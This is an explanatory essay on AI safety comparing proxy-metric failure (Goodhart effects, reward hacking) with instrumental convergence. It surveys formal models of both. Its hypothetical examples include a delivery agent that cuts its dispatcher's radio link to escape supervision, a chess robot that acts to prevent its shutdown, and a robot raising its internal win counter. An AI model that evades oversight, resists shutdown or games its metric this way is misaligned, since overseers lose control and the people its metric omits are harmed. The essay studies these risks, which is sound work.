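# Flawed metrics and convergent subgoals: two concerns about goal-directed AI agents

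## Two ways a metric can lead an AI agent to do harm

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by choosing actions, using what it has learned about the world to predict their results. Its developers usually have to express the goal as something they can measure, such as points in a game, tasks completed or ratings from human judges. AI safety researchers have long had two worries about agents that maximize such a measure. If the measure leaves out something people value, the agent may sacrifice it to get a higher score. The agent may also seek survival, resources or power, because these help with almost any goal.

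The first is the decision-theoretic concern, named after decision theory, the study of how to choose among options whose results are uncertain. The second is the instrumental-convergence concern, so named because agents with very different goals may converge on the same means, or instruments.

### Basic terms

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) roughly defines an artificial agent as a system that has goals in the external world and beliefs about that world, and that behaves in whatever way it believes will best achieve those goals. Developers can build one from a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. They embed the model in software that takes an objective from a user in plain words, has the model draw up a plan, and carries out the plan, revising it as results come in.

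A utility function attaches a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent ranks higher. Because actions rarely have certain results, decision theorists work with expected utility, the average of the utilities of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o)

Here *a* is an action, *o* runs over the possible outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome if the agent takes the action, and u(o) is the outcome's utility. An action with an even chance of an outcome worth 10 or one worth 2 has an expected utility of 6, so an expected-utility maximiser prefers it to a certain 5. As Tarsney points out, this assumption concerns only how the agent picks its means. It leaves the agent's goals entirely open, since any ranking of outcomes will fit. Whether real AI systems maximise anything is disputed.

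Reward is a narrower idea from reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. It is the number a program assigns after the system acts, and training makes actions that earned high numbers more frequent. This shapes the agent's behaviour, but the finished agent does not necessarily have reward as its goal.

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental subgoal because it helps with a final goal, as when a robot recharges its battery to keep delivering parcels.

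A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that developers tell or train an agent to increase in place of what people care about. People often use proxies on one another too. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth lists test scores for education, step counts for health, gross domestic product for welfare and citation counts for good research. Neth contrasts the proxy with true utility, a function that ranks outcomes by everything people care about, which can include fairness and beauty as well as happiness. The model does not assume that anyone could write this function down. Neth uses the term "proxy failure" for cases where true utility falls as the proxy goes up.

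### What each concern needs

According to the decision-theoretic concern, a metric can lead to harm if it omits something that matters and is optimised strongly enough. Optimisation pressure is how strongly a search or training process selects for high scores. Neth describes an academic department that judges its research by counting publications. At first the count and the research improve together. But staff have limited time, and eventually the easiest way to raise the count is to sacrifice something it doesn't measure, such as originality, so the department publishes many variations on one paper. If the department had pushed less hard, it might have stopped while the count was still a fair guide. Proxies can therefore be useful, and Neth does not reject them in general. Neth thinks AI makes the problem worse for two reasons. Developers often train systems under heavy optimisation pressure,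 which will probably increase if they keep adding computing power, and a system used worldwide can spread a failure much further than one person could.

A flawed metric can lead an agent to do harm without the agent working against anybody. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid meant to supply two towns. Because of a fault in its objectives, the system sends power only to the first town during certain storms. People in the second town may suffer badly, but the system does not hack into other computers to improve its calculations or resist when engineers take away its control of the grid.

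The instrumental-convergence concern requires more of the agent. Power here means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, and Carlsmith suggests that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading name for the pursuit of it. To seek power as a means, an agent needs foresight. It has to make and carry out plans using a model of the world that represents with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining or keeping control. It also needs an opportunity, which is an available action that would increase its control by enough to be worth taking. Carlsmith illustrates this with people. Hardly anyone should devote their life to founding a billion-dollar company, because the likely return on the effort is too low, but most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. A person or machine that has not sought power may simply never have had an easy opportunity to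 gain it.

### A delivery agent

A hypothetical example shows how the two concerns differ and how they combine. A company runs a delivery agent that scores one point for each parcel it delivers in a shift. The agent can deliver 8 parcels by driving carefully, or 11 by driving fast and endangering pedestrians, whose safety does not affect its score. Without supervision, it drives fast because that scores more points. This example involves only the decision-theoretic concern, because the agent does harm by following a flawed metric and neither seeks power nor has any use for it.

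The company then appoints a dispatcher, who watches the van over a radio link and stops fast driving half the time, leaving the agent with 3 parcels for that shift. Fast driving now delivers an average of ½ × 11 + ½ × 3 = 7 parcels per shift, fewer than the 8 from careful driving. The pedestrians are safe, but the metric has not changed, and the agent gives their safety no more weight than before. It drives carefully only because the dispatcher has reduced the number of parcels it can expect to deliver by driving fast.

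Finally, suppose the agent can cut the dispatcher's link, which takes as long as delivering one parcel. Cutting the link and driving fast is worth 11 − 1 = 10.

| Situation | Drive carefully | Drive fast | Cut the link, then drive fast | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dispatcher | 8 | 11 | – | Drive fast |
| Dispatcher, secure link | 8 | 7 | – | Drive carefully |
| Dispatcher, vulnerable link | 8 | 7 | 10 | Cut the link, then drive fast |

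The metric leads the agent to do harm, and cutting the link then keeps the dispatcher from correcting it. The agent doesn't value cutting the link for its own sake and would leave the link alone if the dispatcher never interfered.

Suppose the dispatcher stops fast driving with probability *p*, so that fast driving is worth 11 − 8*p*. This falls below 8, the value of driving slowly, once *p* exceeds 3/8. But it falls below 10, the value of cutting the link, once *p* exceeds 1/8. Any dispatcher strict enough to protect the pedestrians therefore also gives the agent a reason to cut the link. If *p* is below 1/8, cutting the link isn't worth the lost parcel, and the agent drives fast with the link intact. The company can keep supervision effective by securing the link so that cutting it would lose the agent more than three parcels.

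Another possible safeguard is to try to keep the radio link out of the agent's model of the world. An agent that models only roads and parcels will not think of cutting the link, however well it drives. But if it happened to cut the link during training and scored 10, it could still pick up the habit without foreseeing the result.

Repairing the metric also helps, but not completely. If the company deducts 5 points for a shift of fast driving, careful driving scores 8 and fast driving 6, even with no dispatcher. But suppose the dispatcher mistakenly halts a careful van in one shift out of four, so that it again delivers only 3 parcels. Careful driving is then worth ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 3 = 6.75, while cutting the link and driving carefully is worth 7. The agent has a reason to escape supervision even though its driving endangers nobody. Carlsmith notes that systems with unproblematic objectives also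 have incentives to seek some forms of power, and adds that the objectives can specify which forms are acceptable. Here the company would have to include the dispatcher's authority in the score as well as pedestrians' safety.

### Goodhart's law

The first concern is older than modern AI. In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. In 1997, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the more general version that people now quote as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..."

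The saying covers two outcomes of very different seriousness, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. In the weak form of the law, pushing the metric too far does not help the true goal, as when a student learns nothing from the last week of cramming for a test. In the strong form, it damages the goal, as the delivery agent does if people value the pedestrians' safety above three parcels. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that which form holds depends on how likely very large gaps between the measure and the goal are.

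### Omohundro's drives

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro developed the second concern in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), which appeared in a conference volume in February 2008. The paper argues that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm. It claims that advanced systems of any design will have drives to model and improve themselves, to clarify their goals and express them as utility functions, to behave roughly as economists' rational agents do, to protect their utility functions from modification and their measurements from corruption, to protect themselves, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro defines drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted." The prediction is therefore about defaults, so a single well-behaved machine would not refute it, and it leaves open how hard the drives are to counteract.

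The argument in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 conference talk (Omohundro, 2009), begins with self-improvement. A system that can make its own algorithms more efficient benefits from the change for the rest of its existence. But a mistake while changing itself could alter its goals, and that would also last. The system therefore has reason to study itself closely, make its goals explicit and remove inconsistencies. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles until it ran out of fuel, without ever being better off by its own standards. An agent free of all such flaws would behave as an expected-utility maximiser. Tarsney and several other philosophers doubt that optimisation will push agents all the way to that point.

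The argument for the later drives is simpler. Omohundro's example is a chess-playing robot. Once turned off, it plays no more chess, so it rates actions that allow this very low and will act to prevent them. More space, time, energy and matter would help it play, and its goal gives it no reason not to take them from others. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) presents the self-protection step as something a nine-year-old can follow. That step assumes what the delivery example had to spell out, that the robot can foresee the shutdown and has some way of preventing it that means losing less chess than the shutdown would. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) instead emphasizes that most goals require physical and computational resources, so subgoals concerning resources arise in a wide variety of systems, which is why they are called drives.

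The chess robot also illustrates a problem with proxy metrics. If its utility function refers to an internal register that counts wins, the robot can do best by raising the number in the register without ever playing. Omohundro holds that a utility function defined over what should happen in the world avoids this problem. His argument is sound, but it assumes the designers can write such a function.

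### Bostrom's two theses

Tarsney, among others, still uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of the idea. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defends two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a very intelligent system could in principle have almost any final goal, including counting the grains of sand on a particular island. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means. This narrow definition lets Bostrom set aside the objection that a fully rational being would grasp what is right and act on it, because a machine could lack that insight and still plan superbly. The thesis covers which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which goals developers will actually produce or how easily they could install the ones they want.

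The instrumental convergence thesis is that certain subgoals raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, so that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom describes five:

- Self-preservation. An agent whose goal reaches into the future can usually do more for it by still being there.
- Goal-content integrity, which means keeping its final goals unchanged. A later version with other goals would work for those instead. For software that can copy itself, Bostrom considers this more basic than the survival of any one copy.
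- Cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning and more information tend to improve decisions.
- Technological perfection, or finding more efficient ways to turn inputs into results.
- Resource acquisition. Matter, energy and computing power can serve almost any project. Even an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips could go on gathering resources to check, and check again, that it had made 32, so long as it had nothing better to do with them.

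Bostrom notes exceptions to nearly all of these subgoals. An agent might alter its own goals so that others can trust its promises. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more knowledge. Expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent if its technology would use too many resources or if it faces rivals of similar strength. For the same reason, Bostrom is uneasy about the word "drive", which suggests an inner urge. For example, filing a tax return serves most people's goals, though nobody has a drive to do it.

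Together, the two theses suggest that an agent may cooperate with people because cooperation currently serves its final goal. Bostrom argues that such an agent would turn on them as soon as harming them served the goal better. The supervised delivery agent is a small example, since it carefully delivers eight parcels a shift for as long as the link is secure.

### How far the contrast goes

Separating the two problems makes them easier to analyze, but many of the same people worry about both. The computer scientist Stuart Russell listed both in a short contribution to an online debate: a utility function that fails to match human values, and a capable system's preference for its own continued existence and for more resources. Tarsney uses decision theory to test the second concern, known as instrumental convergence.

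*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) made a similar division earlier. In its first half, society gets better at achieving what it can measure, such as reported crime or profit, and gradually loses control over what the measures stood for. In the second half, training produces systems that seek influence, because doing well in training is a good way to gain it. Christiano expects the two problems to interact, and sees no clear line between a proxy that has broken down completely and a system that is no longer pursuing the proxy at all. An observer who found the dispatcher's link dead and the van speeding might have trouble telling which had happened.

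How often the first problem leads to the second is an empirical question. Carlsmith expects that an advanced system which plans strategically towards a faulty objective will, by default, also seek power in ways its designers did not intend, but allows for exceptions. The grid system might plan skilfully to favour one town and never consider a plan to take control, perhaps because its training had penalised every visible attempt. Carlsmith suspects that developers would find this hard to arrange, because the system would have to avoid such plans consistently while understanding the world well enough to see that they would work.

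## Mathematical models of maximising an incomplete measure

An agent that maximises a metric has no reason to protect anything the metric leaves out. Russell (2014) argued in *Of myths and moonshine* that if a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often set the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who got his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. But a variable that the objective ignores might also stay where it is or rise along with the score, and mathematical models help to distinguish these cases.

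### A world with a limited budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the state of the world as a list of numbers, one for each feature that people care about. Each feature has a lower bound. A cost function *C* rises whenever any feature rises, and a state is feasible only if its cost is at most zero, so once the cost reaches zero, raising one feature requires lowering another. True utility increases with every feature. The proxy metric depends on only some of them, and the rest are the unmentioned features.

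The agent begins in some feasible state and moves through other feasible states until the proxy is as high as it can go. The model assumes nothing else about the agent's route or the algorithm it uses.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four numbers can add up to no more than 100. The designers can measure revenue easily and engagement quality with some effort, so they build the proxy from those two. In the simulation, true utility rises, levels off and then falls below its starting value. The same happens if they build the proxy from any other pair.

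If no feature can fall below zero, the best feasible state gives each feature a value of 5, for a total of 20. Under the same condition, an agent that maximises the sum of revenue and engagement quality raises both to about 7.07 and leaves diversity and well-being at zero, for a total of about 14.1.

### Why unmentioned features fall to their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent settles in a state where the proxy is at its maximum, every unmentioned feature is at its minimum. Suppose instead that diversity, which the proxy ignores, is still above its minimum in such a state. Reducing diversity slightly would leave the proxy unchanged but lower the cost, because every feature adds to the cost. The agent could then increase revenue slightly without exceeding the original cost. This would raise the proxy, so the proxy was not at its maximum. The same argument applies to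 any other unmentioned feature above its minimum.

The proof does not use true utility. Neth points out that the theorem therefore also applies to proxies that merely correlate with what people care about. For the same reason, the theorem does not show that any harm occurs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the final state "may not even be suboptimal."

The proof depends heavily on the shared budget. If preserving a feature uses none of the budget, the agent gains nothing by sacrificing it. If the feature helps to raise the proxy, as a clean kitchen helps a restaurant's sales, reducing it may even lower the proxy. The assumption that increasing any feature uses up some of the budget excludes both cases. That assumption fits the delivery agent, which could deliver more parcels in the time that careful driving takes, but it won't fit everything people value.

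### Compactness

To show harm, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need a further condition, which Neth calls Compactness. It holds if, for every level of true utility, the set of states that reach at least that level and that the cost function permits is compact, ignoring the lower bounds. In this setting, a set is compact if it includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either undesirable or ruled out by the cost function.

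Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, if Compactness holds, maximising any incomplete proxy eventually brings true utility down to any chosen level or lower, provided that at least one feature the proxy omits has a low enough lower bound. How low that bound must be depends on the chosen level, the proxy and the feature. They also prove the converse, so the guarantee holds exactly when Compactness does.

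The proof extends the earlier argument. Compactness ensures that, among the feasible states with at least the chosen level of true utility, one has the highest proxy score. If the unmentioned feature can be reduced further from that state, the agent can give up some of it to score higher. The new state must have less true utility than the chosen level, because the first state already had the highest score of any feasible state at or above that level.

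When Compactness holds, the usual reason is diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as the extra utility from a small increase in it, divided by the extra cost. Compactness follows if each feature's sensitivity never rises as the feature grows and eventually approaches zero. The result assumes that utility and cost are both sums of separate terms for each feature, and that the extra cost never becomes negligible. Neth gives an example where returns do not diminish, with true utility x + 2y, budget x + y ≤ 5 and proxy y. A unit of budget always adds more utility when spent on y than on x, so the agent can keep trading x for y, and people benefit from every trade. Compactness therefore fails in this example, and the incomplete proxy is harmless.

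### Neth's objections

Neth doubts that Compactness identifies the cases that matter, and uses an example with two features, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. True utility is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. Neither feature can fall below zero, and the budget is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20,

so each extra unit of a feature costs twice as much as the one before it. The best feasible state is about (3.32, 3.32), with a true utility of 6.64. The agent instead goes to about (4.25, 0), where true utility is 4.25.

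Whether this leaves people worse off depends on where the agent began. From (3, 3), true utility falls from 6 to 4.25. From (2, 2), it rises from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't explain the difference. In the second case, the lower bound on beauty protects people because the agent cannot reduce beauty any further. If beauty could fall to −1, true utility would end at about 3.29, and if it could fall to −10, at about −5.68. Starting from (2, 2), the agent does harm only if the lower bound is below about −0.26. The theorem therefore establishes how bad things would become if the lower bounds were low enough, but not whether they are that low.

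The order in which the agent acts also matters. Suppose it first spends the rest of the budget on happiness and cuts beauty only when the budget runs out.

| Starting state | True utility at the start | Highest true utility on the way | True utility when the proxy is at its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6 | 4.25 |

From (2, 2), maximising the proxy is better than doing nothing, but most of the benefit is lost before the proxy reaches its maximum. An agent that stopped at (4, 2) would have left people with 6.

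Neth also objects that Compactness rules out every utility function that is bounded below, meaning that there is a limit to how bad things can get. Such a function has some level of utility that every state reaches, so for that level the set of states in the definition includes everything the cost function permits. That set is unbounded, because lowering a feature always lowers a state's cost, so Compactness fails. Yet people can surely suffer from a bad proxy even when there is a worst possible outcome. Neth adds that unbounded utilities cause their own problems in decisions under uncertainty.

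In the happiness and beauty example, bounding the function changes little. Replacing x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1, loses only Compactness. The new function ranks every state exactly as the old one did, so the agent makes the same choices, and people still prefer (3, 3) to the state it ends in.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two replacements. One, Minimal Balance, holds if every feasible state with the highest true utility has at least one unmentioned feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy drives all the unmentioned features to their minimum, so it cannot produce the best outcome when Minimal Balance holds. Neth compares the features to people bargaining over a fixed pot of resources, with the proxy representing only some of them. A good settlement would not normally leave all the others with nothing.

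Minimal Balance can fail even when Compactness holds. In another of Neth's examples, true utility is x + 2y, the proxy leaves out x, and the constraint is 2^(x+3) + 2^y ≤ 20. Increasing x reduces the possible y so much that the best state has no x at all, so leaving x out of the proxy does no damage.

An outcome can fall short of the best possible world without being worse than the starting state, so Neth's stronger condition, Actual Balance, compares outcomes with the starting state. It holds if some unmentioned feature is above its minimum at the start, and every feasible state where that feature is at its minimum is worse than the start. In the happiness and beauty example, it holds at (3, 3), because no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25. It fails at (2, 2), which is worth only 4. Minimal Balance holds in both cases. Neither condition needs an unbounded utility function. Minimal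 Balance requires only that some states be the best, and Actual Balance requires only that people can rank states as better or worse.

Actual Balance correctly separates the harmful case from the harmless one, but it comes close to assuming its conclusion. If the agent is certain to drive a feature to its minimum, and every state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present, harm follows immediately. Anyone who applies the condition to a real metric has to argue both points from the facts of the case. In Neth's example of the department that counts publications, research with no originality at all would plausibly be worse than the department's current work. It is less clear that originality would fall that far, because journals reject some papers, which in effect raises the minimum. If something kept beauty from falling below 2, for example, the agent that began at (3, 3) would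 end at (4, 2), and true utility would still be 6.

Neth measures the damage in two ways. Ideal proxy loss is the true utility of the best feasible state minus that of the state the agent reaches, about 2.4 in the example. If people could identify and maximise true utility while giving up less than 2.4 units of it in the process, they should do so. Actual proxy loss is the true utility of the starting state minus that of the final state. It is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, from (2, 2). Both measures depend on the size of the differences in utility, not just on how the states are ranked. On the bounded scale from 0 to 1, the actual proxy loss from (3, 3) is only about 0.012, although the states and their order are the same.

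### Proxies with the wrong weights

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) considers proxies that include every feature but trade them off incorrectly, for example by giving the most weight to a feature people care about less. When the set of feasible states is bounded, the harm such a proxy can do depends on the true value of the worst state that some weighting of the features would select.

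Incorrect weights may do much less damage than an omission. With Neth's budget of 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, suppose that true utility is 2x + y and the proxy is x + 2y. Maximising the proxy yields a true utility of 9.21, compared with a possible 10.21. If the proxy had left out x, true utility would have been 4.25. The difference arises because diminishing returns give the agent a reason to keep some of everything its proxy includes.

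A small error can be serious, however, if the proxy rewards a means as though it were an end. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), reaching the final goal earns a large reward *M*, but the agent must then wait a long time in an ordinary state. Suppose the proxy also gives a reward of *M*/20 for each step the agent spends at an intermediate stage. If that wait is much longer than twenty steps, the agent earns a higher average reward by staying at the intermediate stage, so it never finishes the task.

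### Kinds of Goodhart effect

A metric and a goal can also diverge for reasons other than competition for a budget. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of Goodhart effect, which often occur together.

The regressional kind comes from noise. If a score equals the goal plus a random error, the highest scorers will tend to have lucky errors as well as real merit. In an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a basketball team that chose its players by height alone would get good players on average but probably not the best ones. No inexact metric can avoid this effect, though it may be mild. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study the case where goal and error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error. If the two are independent and the goal has variance 4 and the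 error 1, the goal's average value among very high scorers is about 80 per cent of the score, and it keeps rising with the score. They call this benign, even though the correlation between score and goal among those high scorers falls towards zero.

Extremal effects arise when high scores lie outside the range where anyone has observed how the metric relates to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that read too low when the wind exceeds the speeds they were designed for. Neth's example is similar. Between (2, 2) and (4, 2), happiness can rise with no loss of beauty, and an observer who had seen only that range would think the proxy was sound. Beyond it, every gain in happiness is outweighed by the loss of beauty it requires.

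In the causal kind, intervening on a system breaks the link between metric and goal. For example, a teacher who changes students' grades raises the metric without teaching the students anything. Well-meant interventions can also break the link. Someone who uses wind measurements to decide where to build windmills may build so many that the windmills slow the wind.

Adversarial effects need a second agent with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant give the possibly apocryphal example of British authorities in colonial India paying a bounty for dead cobras, and people breeding cobras to collect it. The budget model does not include such effects, since its agent only maximises the proxy it was given.

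How bad these effects become depends on how the error in a metric is distributed and how it relates to the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang assumed that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop that assumption and construct a case where very large errors are fairly common and tend to occur where the goal is low. Selecting for ever higher scores then drives the average value of the goal down to zero, its minimum. In the earlier work, heavier tails, meaning more frequent extreme errors, made the effects worse, but in this case the goal falls faster when the tails are lighter. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that Goodhart effects do not mean that every proxy is harmful or that more optimisation is always worse.

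### When nobody can hack a proxy

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy is safe no matter how an agent raises its score. They compare policies, which are rules for what to do in each situation. A proxy is hackable if, for some pair of policies, it ranks one higher and the true reward ranks the other higher. Otherwise it is unhackable, and raising the proxy score can never lower the true reward.

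Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, because cleaning the kitchen can at most make up for neglecting one of the other rooms. Ignoring differences in value can also be safe. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the robot can safely treat them as equal, but not if the kitchen is worth 3, which is more than the other two combined. As a rule of thumb, Skalse and colleagues suggest that details are safe to leave out if all of them together matter less than any one detail that remains.

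This safety disappears if the robot may act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability ½ and does nothing else, while another always cleans the kitchen and does nothing else. The proxy that ignores the kitchen gives these policies ½ and 0, but their true values are ½ and 1, so the proxy ranks them in the wrong order. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that across all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats every policy as equally good. This result still holds when only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy are considered. However, for any finite set of policies that differ in what they do, some useful unhackable proxy exists.

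The result requires neither a shared budget nor diminishing returns, so it applies far more widely than the theorems about Compactness, but it establishes much less. A proxy is hackable if it misranks a single pair of policies, even if the difference is tiny and the agent would never come across either policy in training. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking. A definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) is closer to Neth's actual proxy loss. Under that definition, a proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximises it does worse, by the true reward, than a chosen baseline such as typical human driving.

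### How much information a safe objective needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) avoids two weaknesses that Neth identified by using a model in which the true reward lies between −1 and 1 and actions have uncertain results. The paper examines how much information about people's values a designer must supply to make a fixed objective safe for a highly capable agent. The objective scores only outcomes, not how the agent brought them about.

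Marklund and colleagues compare the agent with two baselines. One is a policy chosen without any knowledge of the world or of people's values, such as an untrained robot controller, which would probably make the robot fall over. The other is a highly capable agent that maximises an arbitrary objective. They assume that the second does far worse, because it has the skill to rearrange the world in pursuit of that objective. They place the safety threshold between the two baselines and count anything below it as a catastrophe.

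To meet the threshold, the designer must supply at least

(1/p) × D

bits of information. Here *p* is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face and taken for the most attainable outcome. *D* measures how far the safety threshold lies above the value of pursuing an arbitrary objective, with an adjustment for how much that value varies. The designer cannot simply describe one good outcome, because the agent may have no way to reach it. The objective must cover enough outcomes for at least one good one to be attainable.

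Whether this amount is prohibitive depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the adjusted value of pursuing an arbitrary objective is 0.01, and *p* is one in a billion. The bound is then about 2.3 billion bits, or roughly 290 megabytes, far less than the text developers use to train a large language model. Marklund and colleagues reach millions or billions of terabytes for a coding agent because they assume that specifying even one safe outcome could take terabytes. Both figures are lower bounds, so the real requirement could be higher.

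The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. This is a strong assumption because people who dislike one blackout will dislike most others. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes with equal value and argue that the requirement stays enormous. They treat a whole group as no easier to reach than a single outcome in it. But an agent will often have many ways to reach a broad group, which makes the bound smaller.

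Their other main result is more encouraging. Under a mild condition, even a little information about people's values is enough to design a proxy that does some good, provided the agent optimises it only to a limited degree. As in the happiness and beauty example, a proxy may be useful up to a point even if it fails when an agent maximises it fully.

### Neth's dilemma for decision theory

Decision theory recommends maximising expected utility, which requires choosing a utility function. Neth argues that broad and narrow functions are both bad choices. Nobody can write down and calculate with a broad function that covers everything people care about. A narrow function, such as income or years of life saved, is easy to use but leaves out things that matter, and maximising it eventually does harm if Actual Balance holds. Neth concludes that decision procedures which maximise a fixed metric are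 often self-defeating in the long run, and applies this to cost-benefit analysis and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources.

This is a stronger objection to maximising a metric than to using one. An analyst who compares the costs and benefits of two bridges picks one and stops, and may never come near the extreme states where features the metric leaves out reach their minimum. The dilemma is more serious for an agent that keeps searching for higher scores and can reach them.

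The model does not determine how soon the harm begins. The theorems describe where an agent ends up if it continues for long enough, and true utility might peak after an hour or after a century. Predicting the timing would require knowing how the agent searches, or measuring what happens as optimisation pressure increases, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) does.

The model also assumes that only the agent changes the world. No other agent competes with it, bargains with it or tries to stop it. Rivals or accidents might keep it from driving a feature to its minimum, but they might equally make things worse.

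Only Neth's appendix covers uncertainty. It replaces the value of each feature with its expected value, which preserves the theorems but ignores how features occur together. For example, one town might have both water and electricity on half of all days and neither on the rest, while another has only water on half of all days and only electricity on the rest. Both towns have the same average amounts of water and electricity, so the model cannot distinguish them, even though the difference would matter to their residents.

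## Mathematical models of survival, resource and power seeking

The theorems about proxy metrics don't model attempts to survive, gather resources or gain control. Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that such attempts would be common. Later writers tested this with mathematical models, and their results depend on the exact version of the claim they tested.

### Usefulness, pursuit and catastrophe

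Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects to Bostrom's inference from what would help an agent to what the agent is likely to do. Suppose an agent's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Better technology might help with deliveries, but stopping to develop it would only delay the milk. As with Carlsmith's billion-dollar company, something useful may not be worth the effort and risk of pursuing it.

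Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes the same distinction and adds a stronger claim that arguments about catastrophic risk need. In plain terms, the three claims are:

- Usefulness. Things such as survival and power would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals.
- Pursuit. A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic pursuit. They are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

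Thorstad has many goals that money would help with, but also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law, and so would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a related point about survival, that even if self-preservation helps with one of an agent's goals, it may not help with all of them taken together. The delivery agent, for instance, cuts the radio link only when doing so is worth losing a parcel, and nothing leads it to attack the dispatcher.

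Whether power is even useful depends on how it is defined. Gallow points out that if power means the ability to pursue one's goals at no cost, then it is useful by definition, but free birthday candles are useful in the same sense. If power means having more options, it can be a burden, since more options take longer to consider and may make others resentful. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* adds that these arguments need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and expresses doubt that the existing accounts support the conclusions about danger.

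### Resources in a divided universe

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents one of the first formal models. The model divides the universe into regions. The agent allocates a stock of resources among them, and the resources in a region determine what it can do there. Its total utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to each region's final state. The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's state does not affect the sum.

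Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it returns all the resources it uses and at some point produces more. Building solar panels is an example, because they eventually generate more energy than it took to make them. If the agent is indifferent to a region that offers a cheap lunch, and the extra resources would let it do better elsewhere, then every optimal plan takes resources from that region. The same is true of a region the agent cares about, as long as it would gain more elsewhere than it could possibly lose there.

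They illustrate this with a "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently destroys the bit and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible, but may value the 1s in some regions more than those in others.

In a small example, people live in region H, whose bits are 1 and 0, and they like that pattern. Region G has two 0s, and the agent gets one point for each 1 in G.

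| Value to the agent of each 1 in H | What the agent does | Final H | Final G | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Burns both bits in H to fill G | destroyed | 1, 1 | 2 |
| ¼ | Burns both bits in H to fill G | destroyed | 1, 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Burns a bit in G to fill H | 1, 1 | one bit destroyed, 0 | 4 |

If the agent left H alone, it would have to burn one bit in G to turn the other into a 1. It would then score 1, 1¼ or 3, depending on the value of a 1 in H. The people in H lose their pattern in every row, including the last, where the agent values their region more than its own.

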